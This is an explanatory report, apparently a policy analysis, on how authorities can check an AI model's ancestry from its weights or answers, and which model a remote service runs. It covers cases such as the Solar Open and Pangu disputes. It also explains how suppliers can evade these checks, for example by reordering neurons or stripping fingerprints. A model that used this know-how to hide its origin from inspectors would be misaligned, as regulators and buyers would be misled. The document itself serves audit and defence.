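An independent auditor could inspect parts of a model's production that no witness saw. SLSA suggests that buyers might require certification from a trusted third party, but an importer in Europe may have no way to judge an auditor in the maker's country. Governments can address this through mutual recognition, in which each accepts assessments by bodies the other has approved. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, assessment bodies from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU can already do the work of European ones if they meet equivalent requirements.

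Mutual recognition works best between governments that already trust each other. An agreement can establish that a foreign auditor is competent, but not that the auditor's government will refrain from interfering when the model belongs to a national champion. An authority worried about interference would do better to obtain the data and repeat the fine-tuning on its own machines.

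## Can a model's weights reveal what it was built from?

An inspector with the weights of two models can usually tell whether they are related, even if one has had a lot of further training. Showing that a model has no ancestor is much harder, and weights do not reveal distillation. The triage importer can get the weights of both the assistant and its claimed base model, so it can check the maker's claim about the base model without relying on the maker's records.

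### Why descendants resemble their ancestor

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights. Many different sets of weights can do the same job about equally well, and the random start strongly influences which set training produces. Two models with different random starts therefore end up with different weights, even if they share the same architecture and training data. Fine-tuning instead starts from a parent model's trained weights and usually changes them only slightly.

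A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights a and b,

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the lists are identical apart from their overall scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning changes the parent's weights by 5 percent of their overall size, in a random direction, the child's similarity to its parent is about 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or 0.999. Even a random change as large as the weights themselves would leave a similarity of about 0.71. Two unrelated random lists of a million numbers typically score within about 0.001 of zero.

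In practice, models with separate random starts can still show a small similarity. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.089 between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but started from different random weights. The similarity between Llama 2 and its chat version was above 0.99.

### Comparisons that survive reordering

Reordering a layer's neurons defeats direct comparison as well as hashing. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled neurons in the Llama 2 chat model, its similarity to the base model fell from almost 1 to almost 0.

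HuRef, a method from 2024, avoids this by comparing products of weight tables. In the notation used earlier for a pair of layers, reordering the neurons leaves the product of the two tables unchanged:

W₂Pᵀ × PW₁ = W₂W₁.

HuRef applies this idea to a model's attention layers, which determine how much each piece of text affects the others. According to *ImF* (2025), HuRef can identify a base model because the directions of the weights in these layers stay stable after the initial training.

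Thakur and Khoury use similar products from other layers, but first remove a pattern that independently trained models also share. They subtract the average of each square product table's diagonal entries from every entry on that diagonal. They then calculate the cosine similarity between what is left of the two models' tables at each layer, and average the results. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another descendant, scored 0.996. None of seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004.

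REEF, also from 2024, compares activations, which are the values that a model's neurons take while it processes text. The inspector gives both models the same questions and records the activations in one layer. For each model, it builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of questions. It then centres the two tables, K and L, by subtracting their averages, and computes

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ ÷ (‖K‖ × ‖L‖),

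which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. The order of the neurons drops out because each entry in a table compares two questions, not two neurons. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) confirmed that REEF's scores hardly change when someone reorders a model's neurons.

REEF's accuracy depends on the task. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), both HuRef and REEF identified the right base model for all 48 descendants of six model families. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran REEF on 34 models, REEF ranked the right ancestor first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. Choosing the closest of six families is also easier than deciding whether two models are related, which is what an authority usually needs to know.

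*Spanner* (2026) reports results for that harder task, using 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. At a threshold that allowed at most 1 percent false alarms, REEF caught 30 percent of the related pairs and HuRef caught 87 percent. AWM, a 2025 method that matches up the layers of two models before comparing their weights, caught all of them. Spanner's own method caught 97 percent, and unlike AWM it can compare models with different tokenizers. AWM's developers chose the test pairs, which may have helped their method.

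### A test with an exact p-value

A similarity score leaves the inspector to decide how high is suspicious. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, instead calculate how often unrelated models would look this similar by chance. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two sets of weights are independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂.

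The tests treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

To test this, the inspector makes many copies of the first model and shuffles the neurons in each. If the models are unrelated, the order of the first model's neurons has no connection to the second model, so the original should resemble the second model no more than the shuffled copies do. If the original resembles it more than all T copies do, the p-value is 1/(T + 1), or 0.01 with 99 copies.

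Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut. They pair each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then check whether the pairs fall in the same order. Their statistic is the Spearman correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of neurons in the layer and dᵢ is the difference between the positions of the two neurons in pair i. With four neurons, if neuron 1 pairs with 1, 2 with 2 and so on, every difference is zero and r is 1. If neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0. A layer of Llama 2's smallest version has 11,008 neurons, so unrelated models should almost never produce a correlation above about 0.03. The test then combines the p-values from all 32 layers.

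Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the computer could store at full precision. One of the models derived from Llama 2, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights and data order, and the test gave no sign that they were related.

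The p-value is exact if the first model's training method treated all the neurons in a layer alike, as standard methods do. The test requires no assumption about the second model, so a developer can check someone else's model without trusting them and still know the risk of a false accusation. The p-value does not limit the risk of missing a related model, however. A supplier could evade this test by reordering the neurons.

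Zhu and colleagues have a second test for that situation. In many language models, each neuron has two separate sets of incoming weights. The test feeds the same text to both models and matches the neurons of one to those of the other twice, once using the values from each set. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree, whatever order the neurons are in. The result is not an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had probably used from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to build a 3-billion-parameter model.

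None of these tests shows which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats that as a separate problem to solve after establishing that the models are related. If the triage assistant matches its claimed base model, the maker may have fine-tuned that model directly or started from somebody else's fine-tuned version of it. Release dates can help, but they do not rule out an unpublished model in between.

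### Heavy retraining and disguise

Ordinary modifications leave most of the signal intact. In Thakur and Khoury's tests on small language models, quantized versions with 8 or 6 bits per weight scored 0.999 against their parents, and models with up to 70 percent of their weights removed still scored at least 0.855. They did not test 4-bit models like the triage assistant. Rounding to 4 bits is coarser, but I expect it to leave more than enough of the signal for a clear result.

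Heavy retraining lowers the score more. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a large amount of code, scored only 0.336 on Thakur and Khoury's measure. That is still far higher than the score of any unrelated model they tested, but an inspector who expected all descendants to score above 0.9 would have missed the link to Llama 2.

Deliberate disguise may hide a model's ancestry better than retraining alone. Zhu and colleagues found that their second test detects changes that HuRef misses, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. But on small networks, Thakur and Khoury found that an attacker could lower their score to the threshold for unrelated models while losing only 1.5 percent of the model's performance. Getting reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 percent. Many sellers would accept a 1.5 percent loss, so if a model's maker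 had a reason to disguise it, a low score is weak evidence that the model is original.

### Why distillation leaves no trace

A distilled student usually starts from its own random weights. The teacher's answers don't reveal the arrangement of its neurons, and the student can learn to give similar answers with a completely different arrangement. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, while unrelated models scored 0.003. A test of weights therefore can't support or refute an accusation that a Chinese laboratory distilled an American model.

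The word "distill" in a model's name can also be misleading. *AttnDiff* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen's weights on answers from R1. A test of the weights should detect Qwen but not R1. The same test should detect only Llama in the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from Llama, so that model would look entirely American.

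### The accusation against Solar Open

A dispute in South Korea shows what can go wrong when an accuser uses an untested statistic. The science ministry was running a contest to develop home-grown AI models and provided teams with computing and data. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs Sionic AI, claimed that a rival startup, Upstage, had derived its entry, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. That would have broken the contest's rule that teams train their models from scratch.

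Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm weights are short lists of numbers that rescale the values passing through a network. They normally start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training, so almost any two lists have a high cosine similarity.

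The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which are exact opposites. Their Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after this subtraction, is −1.

Sionic AI later published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It added two models for comparison: INTELLECT-3, a known descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either. The table gives approximate results for the layers where each pair looked most similar.

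| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Parent and child | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The unrelated model scored as high as the accused one, so the original statistic could not show copying. The Pearson correlation did separate INTELLECT-3, the known derivative, from the other models. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90 percent of the LayerNorm values in INTELLECT-3's first few layers, so its high score was not just the result of unchanged values. Still, Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights are not enough to decide the question either way, and recommended HuRef and REEF.

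On January 2, before the correction, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a public session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online, according to Digital Today. He said that the LayerNorm weights made up only about 0.0004 percent of the model. This was a good reply to the accusation, but he went too far when he added that the other 99.9996 percent was therefore completely different from other models. Ko had not examined those weights, so his analysis gave no evidence about them either way.

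Kim also compared the tokenizers. About 80,000 of Solar Open's 196,000 entries, or 41 percent, also appear in GLM's. He said related tokenizers usually share more than 70 percent. This suggests Upstage built its own tokenizer, but it is weak evidence about the weights, since a developer can combine old weights with a new tokenizer.

Upstage's best evidence was its training records. KoreaTechDesk reports that Kim showed logs, checkpoints and curves in which the model's error started high and gradually fell, while its scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose. A model with random weights can do little better than guess. If it has 196,000 possible tokens to choose from, its average error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token) should start near ln 196,000, or about 12.2. A model built on GLM's weights would normally start much lower, because it could already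 predict text.

A plausible curve is easy to fake, so the checkpoints are better evidence. An inspector with the files can run them to confirm the scores and test whether the early ones resemble GLM. The inspector can also repeat a short stretch of training between two checkpoints, although forgers have beaten some versions of that check. Outside records could also help. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that the government rented the contest's GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver, so those companies may have records of how much computing Upstage used. Both were competing against Upstage, so they had little reason to help it.

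Ko apologised within days. In a statement quoted by Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, he accepted that similar layer values were not enough to show that the models shared weights, and said he had raised the suspicion "without rigorous verification". Later that month, the ministry announced that Upstage had met the contest's requirements. Experts criticised how the company had credited other people's work, but did not consider this a reason to fail it.

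### Naver's borrowed encoders

The ministry did exclude another contestant, Naver Cloud. It announced on January 15 that the company would not advance to the second stage because its model used encoders from Qwen. An encoder here is a separate neural network that turns images or sound into numbers the language model can use.

The evidence came from Naver itself, so no lineage test was necessary. According to a translated transcript of the briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Naver had stated in its technical report that it used an existing open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. The ministry also said it had checked the other teams' technical reports and found that they met the requirements. Checking reports would not expose a company that left such encoders out. An inspector could easily detect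 unchanged weights, though, by comparing each table of weights with Qwen's public files.

The ministry defined a home-grown model as one whose developer sets the starting weights and then forms and optimises them through its own training. Earlier in the month, KoreaTechDesk had reported a slightly fuller version, which required random starting weights and complete training records, and ruled out any reuse of trained weights. At the briefing, Ryu emphasised that Naver had left the encoders frozen, which makes it less clear whether Naver would have passed if it had trained Qwen's encoders a little further. It would still have failed under KoreaTechDesk's version, but a company could read Ryu's answer as allowing this.

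Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. Kan and colleagues add that the government had not made clear what teams could borrow, and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry said Naver had never asked. It promised more specific standards for the next stage, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself. I think Naver's complaint about the timing was fair, although the organizers of a contest for independent models were always likely to object to a competitor's unmodified weights.

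### Huawei's Pangu and Qwen

A similar accusation against Huawei used a better statistic than Ko's, though it was still not very well tested. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B. They measured how widely the weights varied within each attention layer, then compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last in each model. The two models' patterns had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

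That July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. It said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, without building on another company's model, and had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used.

The correlation is suspicious, but I don't think it is conclusive. The method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per type of attention table, and patterns that short can look alike by chance or because two developers used similar training methods. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9, not far below the disputed pair. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated ones would score above 0.92. Huawei published Pangu's weights, so anyone can apply a stronger test. The company could also support its denial by letting an independent inspector examine its early checkpoints.

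### What an authority would need

Before accusing a company, an authority needs a statistic that has already worked on models whose ancestry is known. It should also choose the statistic and the threshold before looking at the disputed model. Otherwise, it can try dozens of comparisons and report whichever one looks worst for the company.

It also needs unrelated models for comparison, preferably with the same architecture, which can be scarce. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if they score higher than every unrelated model in the comparison. With n independent comparison models, the lowest p-value this rule can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). They had seven for Llama 2, which gives 1/8, however large the gap between the scores. To reach 1 percent, an authority would need 99 comparison models. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by shuffling neurons to create its own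 comparisons. I would use it first, then run their second test if the result suggested that the models were unrelated.

To verify a claim that a model has no parent, the authority also needs training logs and checkpoints, because it can't compare the model with every possible ancestor. It can ask the developer for the model's starting weights and a series of checkpoints, and check whether they lead to the finished model. A developer who expects the claim to be disputed can deposit hashes of the checkpoints with the authority during training.

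The triage maker's claim is simpler to check because it names a parent model. The importer can convert the 4-bit weights back to a higher-precision format and run both tests in an afternoon. The conversion makes the weights comparable with the base model's, though it does not recover the lost precision. A clear match would be strong evidence that the assistant comes from the named model or a close relative. If neither test found a match, the maker would need to explain why, since a model fine-tuned from the named parent should pass easily. The importer cannot run these tests on the version that hospitals reach through the API.

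## Can a model's answers reveal what it was built from?

An inspector who can only ask questions can often tell which model a product descends from, if the supplier is not trying to hide it. The answers are weaker evidence than a comparison of weights, and the published tests are wrong too often to settle an accusation on their own. But when hospitals use the triage assistant through the API, the importer can examine only its answers.

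### Counting agreements

A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its parent's tendencies, including trivial ones such as which word it adds to a half-finished sentence. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this. The inspector sends the same unfinished sentences to the suspect, the supposed parent and several unrelated models, which serve as controls, and records the first token that each one adds. Sentences like "To be or not to" are no use, because almost every model completes them the same way. The agreement between the suspect and the supposed parent is

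μ = number of prompts on which both give the same token ÷ number of prompts.

The inspector calculates the same figure for the suspect and each control. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more than with any control.

Suppose the triage assistant agrees with its named base model on 45 percent of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 38 percent. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives

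z = (0.45 − 0.38) ÷ √(2 × 0.415 × 0.585 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.2,

where 0.415 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. With only 100 prompts, the same gap would give a z of about 1, which is weak evidence.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. In a search through all the possible parents with 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The task is easier when the inspector names one suspected parent in advance, as in the triage importer's case, and nearly every match reported was then correct.

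Sending more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false accusations. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 39 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 38 percent, 1,000 prompts are too few to distinguish the two rates. With 100,000 prompts, z is about 4.6, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test measures unusual similarity, which can have causes other than ancestry, such as two developers training on similar text.

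The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. With four randomly chosen controls, 55 percent of accusations were correct in a set of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10 percent in a more varied set. Nikolić and colleagues note that two independent models for medical diagnosis may give very similar answers because they cover the same subject. The triage importer should include other medical models among its controls, or it could mistake similar medical vocabulary for common ancestry.

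### Searching for an unnamed ancestor

An authority that suspects a hidden base model may not know which one to look for. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* offers a procedure for testing a pool of candidates. It measures how closely each candidate's answers match the suspect model's, then shuffles the scores among the candidates many times to check how often chance produces a result as extreme as the closest candidate's. If this happens rarely, the procedure adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, until no remaining candidate is unusually close.

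The experiments covered 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and normally used 100,000 prompts. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two real ancestors, the list included both of them 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 names on average.

The procedure has a mathematical guarantee that, at the 95 percent setting and with enough prompts, the list should include every true ancestor in the pool at least 95 percent of the time. The guarantee does not limit how many non-ancestors end up on the list. The proof assumes that the true ancestors are the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect model's. In Nikolić and colleagues' two sets of models, the true parent came first in 93 and 89 percent of cases, so the assumption sometimes fails. It is less reliable for grandparents, because similarity fell with each generation, although grandparents still mostly stood out from unrelated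 models.

### Better questions

A few hundred well-chosen prompts can replace thousands of random ones. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* presents LLMPrint, a program that searches for prompts that leave the base model almost undecided between two words. Any competent model will name Paris as the capital of France, so that answer identifies nobody. A near tie depends on accidents of training that an unrelated model is unlikely to share. For each pair of words, LLMPrint adjusts the prompt to minimise

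−log σ(d) + α|d|,

plus a term that keeps all other words unlikely. Here d is the first word's lead over the second in the model's internal scores, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the probability that the model picks the first word if it has to choose between the two. The first part of the formula rewards a preference for the first word, and the second penalises a large lead. If α is 0.3, the two parts balance when the model picks the first word 70 percent of the time.

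The inspector sends 300 of these prompts to the suspect model and counts how many of the base model's preferences it shares. If the API returns only text, the inspector sends each prompt 100 times to see which word comes up more often. The researchers tested about 700 descendants of five base models. From text alone, LLMPrint found 81 to 98 percent of each base model's descendants and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 percent of the other models. Most of the descendants it missed had lost much of their general ability during retraining or quantization. The low false-alarm rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other models all descended from the remaining four base models, so testing hundreds of them did not amount to hundreds of independent trials.

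Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, describe a program of the same name that tests whether a suspect model repeats the mistakes of its supposed ancestor. The program gives the ancestor 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and keeps 40 that the ancestor consistently answers with the same wrong option, which an unrelated model seldom chooses. The inspector then puts each question to the suspect four times, with the options in different orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the ancestor's mistakes.

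In one example, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 made the same choice as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the same company trained separately, did so on 10, as would be expected from guessing. In a larger trial of 770 model pairs, Stemma found 88 percent of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of the unrelated ones. Since that meant at most six false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs, the real false alarm rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

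The same trial showed that the older tests do badly when the models being compared receive different prompts. Chat products add text to each question before the model receives it, and an outsider usually can't remove that text. When many suspects received prompts with added text and the ancestor sometimes received bare ones, Nikolić and colleagues' test found only 19 percent of the related pairs. When every model received bare prompts, it found 82 percent, not far behind Stemma's 90. LLMPrint also did badly with mismatched prompts, but Zhang, Safronov and Martin ran a reduced version because the full one would have taken more than 240 days on a single GPU.

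LLMPrint and Stemma both need the ancestor's internal scores, so an outsider can use them only if the ancestor is open-weight or its developer helps. The largest base model in any of these four studies had 20 billion parameters, while the triage assistant's base model has 70 billion. Stemma also has nothing to score if a specialised product like this assistant responds to every general knowledge question by asking for the patient's symptoms, which an honest maker may have sensibly designed it to do.

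### Asking a model its name

When someone asks a product which model it is, the reply may come from text inserted before the question. Zhang, Safronov and Martin reproduce the template that formats messages for Qwen2.5's chat models. If the operator supplies no system prompt, the template inserts one that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." An operator can replace that sentence with one that gives any other name.

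Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new name. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's name, even if the two share no weights. An unexpected name is therefore a good reason to run a proper test, but the expected name is almost no evidence of a model's origin.

### Descent or distillation?

Weights show descent and contain no trace of distillation. Answers can reflect both, and different tests respond to different parts of the mixture.

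*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) examined two models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, that had both been trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT models. A method that assigns texts to model families by patterns in the writing attributed both to GPT. Stemma's benchmark, by contrast, counts a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers as a descendant of Mistral. An inspector could therefore run two sound tests on one product and get two different correct names, one for the model it was built on and one for the model whose answers it was trained on.

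Other researchers try to identify the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the base model it came from, so that similarities the base model already had to a teacher do not count as evidence of distillation. This works only if the inspector has the right base model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) warns that mistakenly using a version from after the distillation can mask the effect. There may also be no single teacher to identify, because developers have trained so many models on each other's outputs. For its controlled experiments, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* mostly chose models from different American companies, whose terms restrict such training.

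With API access alone, an inspector often can't tell whether a suspect model was built from another model's weights or only trained on its answers. The triage maker could start from a cheaper base model and train it on answers from the model named in its documents, making the two agree more often. A match in answers therefore supports the maker's claim, but less strongly than a match in weights would.

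### Marks that the developer plants

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a mark before release. Researchers do not agree on what to call these marks. *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024) says people often confuse watermarks with fingerprints, while *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses several planted watermarks as types of fingerprint. In practice, any inspector can look for a feature that a model already has, but a planted mark is there only if somebody added it in advance.

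The simplest mark is a secret question and answer. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. If a suspect product gives that answer, it probably descends from the marked model. The developer has to plant the pair before publishing the weights.

These pairs can be fragile. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two earlier question-and-answer schemes on three models. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, one scheme no longer worked on any of them. The other failed on two models and worked 40 percent of the time on the third. Adding a system prompt alone defeated one of the schemes on two models. The paper's own mark, which affects many answers instead of a few secret ones, survived all of these changes.

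Developers can also write a mark directly into the weights. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates the weight changes from a text description, so each mark doesn't need a separate round of training. Most of the marked models kept their marks after quantization and after fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of them medical conversations. That is encouraging for a product like the triage assistant. Some marks of this type also show up in the model's answers, but others are visible only in the weights, so an inspector who has only an API can't check for them.

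An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that a model produces. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the division changes with the preceding words. The model slightly favours one half. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. Ordinary text should contain about n/2 of them in n tokens, so if a text contains g, the checker calculates

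z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4).

If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, the z-score is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 tries. A service operator can add the watermark as the model writes, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has to train the model to produce it, because users can switch off any separate software that adds it.

A mark placed in a model's answers can sometimes pass to a student model trained on them. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) marked the answers of a small Qwen model (3 billion parameters) in one subject, school mathematics, and then trained new models on its outputs. It could still identify the marked teacher when mathematics made up only 5 percent of the training data. Five earlier schemes failed in every distillation test. One success with a small teacher is a weak basis for policy, but if larger trials confirm it, developers would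 have a way to detect distillation. However, the mark would identify the teacher, which may not be the student's parent.

All these marks depend on the original developer's help, which is a drawback for an authority. The developer has to plant the mark, keep the key, and then either share the key or run the test itself. A company will gladly do this when somebody has broken its licence terms, but DeepSeek has much less reason to help American officials find and remove its models. A mark that the triage maker planted in the finished assistant would help hospitals recognise that product later, but would reveal nothing about the base model.

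### Suppliers who try to hide

The main results for all four lineage tests apply to suppliers that do nothing to evade them, such as those that are careless or only rename a model. These results are a poor guide to how the tests would perform against a supplier that expects an inspection.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes, most of them planted marks, while keeping the models useful to ordinary customers. For eight of the schemes, every test query failed to identify the model. For the ninth, 94 percent of queries failed, and for the tenth, a watermark that appears only in answers on certain subjects, 65 percent failed. The designers of many such schemes had described them as robust but had mainly tested them against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning.

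More recent schemes have done better, at least in their designers' own tests. LLMPrint failed completely against a supplier who had the exact test prompts, but still detected nearly all the suspect models when the supplier knew only the general method. *The Shape of Ownership* also reports that its marks survived active attacks. Independent attacks on such schemes have usually been tougher than their designers' own, so an authority should wait for independent tests before relying on either result.

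Keeping the prompts secret helps, but every test of a remote service sends them to the supplier's servers, so an authority should assume that prompts are no longer secret once used. With LLMPrint, generating a new set of prompts for an 8-billion-parameter base model takes about 60 hours on one GPU, which is affordable. Stemma draws its questions from a public collection, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin suggest using private questions to defend against suppliers who prepare for the test.

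### False claims of ownership

The accuser may be the dishonest party. A company could use a lineage test to harass a competitor or demand a share of its revenue, and a government could use one to keep a foreign product out.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) showed that a dishonest accuser could win a claim against models made independently by others, including the one behind Amazon's image recognition service Rekognition. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that later fingerprinting methods were also vulnerable. The accuser presents a feature that many models share as though it were unique to the accuser's own. According to *iSeal* (2025), anyone who holds a copy of a model can also extract its existing fingerprints and claim to be its owner.

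A planted mark doesn't protect against false claims if the accuser can choose it after testing the disputed model. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected reply to any one question. An accuser who privately tries 5,000 questions will find about five that work, and can present one as a mark it planted years ago. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* proposes that developers register their marks with a third party, and argues that users can safely treat a claim based on an unregistered mark as forged. The registration also has to be older than the disputed model, or the accuser could still choose a mark that fits.

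Registration does not fully solve the problem. *FIT-Print* describes a dishonest accuser who registers a fingerprint designed to match other models too, then claims models that appear later. Whoever runs the register must test each fingerprint on unrelated models and reject any fingerprint that matches them. *iSeal* proposes that a judge assign the questions and expected replies, which leaves the accuser less room to pick convenient ones. A European authority could do this work, but it would need a large and varied collection of models.

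### How many accusations would be wrong?

A test can produce many false accusations even if suppliers make no effort to evade it, because most suppliers are probably honest. Suppose 1,000 AI products are on the market and the suppliers of 50 of them hide a foreign base model. A test that detects 90 percent of those 50 will correctly flag 45. If it also flags 5 percent of the other 950, or about 48 products, more than half of the flagged products will have been flagged wrongly.

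| Honest products wrongly flagged | Correct accusations | Wrong accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 45 | about 48 | 49 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 | about 10 | 83 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 45 | about 1 | 98 percent |

The result also depends on how common the offence is. If only 5 of the 1,000 products contained a hidden foreign base model, the test with a 5 percent error rate would wrongly flag about 50 products for every 4 or 5 it flagged correctly. Comparing each product with many possible ancestors increases the number of false matches. At an error rate of 1 percent per comparison, checking a product against 50 ancestors gives a 39 percent chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent. The authority would then wrongly flag about 375 of the 950 honest products.

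An error rate of 0.1 percent would be good enough for most purposes, but it is hard to show that a test achieves it. If a test makes no mistakes on n unrelated models, the inspector can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, the test would have to make no mistakes on about 3,000 unrelated models. Stemma's trial had 672 unrelated pairs, drawn from just seven groups of models. Adding more descendants of the same few base models would not help much, because a test that mistakes one of them for a relative will probably make the same mistake with others from the same base.

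The 5 percent test is still useful for screening. It would narrow the 1,000 products to about 93, including 45 of the 50 offenders. The authority could then demand the weights and training records for those 93. A product that passed would have about a 0.6 percent chance of hiding a foreign base model, down from 5 percent before the test. That chance would be much higher if offenders had learned to evade the test, since they would all be among the products that passed.

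These results alone are not enough to justify fining a supplier or banning a product. Zhang, Safronov and Martin reject using Stemma as the sole basis for enforcement, and advise combining it with documents, development records and other technical evidence. If two tests of answers each wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest products and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the wrong accusations from 48 to about 2. The actual benefit would be smaller, because both tests may well flag an honest medical model that resembles the suspected ancestor due to similar training data. Comparing weights is a better second step because similar training data alone should not produce a match. If the supplier offers only a remote service, the authority first has to establish that the weights it receives are the ones the service uses.

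## How can an outsider tell which model a remote service runs?

An inspector that can run its own copy of the declared model can usually detect a service running a different one by asking a few hundred ordinary questions. The evidence is much weaker if the service sends only a few requests to another model, or if the supplier recognises the inspector. Stronger evidence requires the supplier's cooperation.

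The triage importer can't directly check which model serves the hospitals that use the API. The weights stay on the maker's servers abroad, the maker can replace them overnight, and the importer sees only the answers. But the maker says the API runs the same weights as the version hospitals install, and the importer has those. The importer can run the installed version on its own machine and compare its answers with the API's.

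A test to identify the model behind a remote service should detect fine-tuning and quantization. A lineage test isn't enough, because it should still match a model to its ancestor after either change. For example, a service that ran last year's version of a triage assistant instead of the current one would pass any lineage test despite being the wrong product.

### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated this as a standard statistical problem. The inspector asks the service and a reference copy the same questions, each question several times, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

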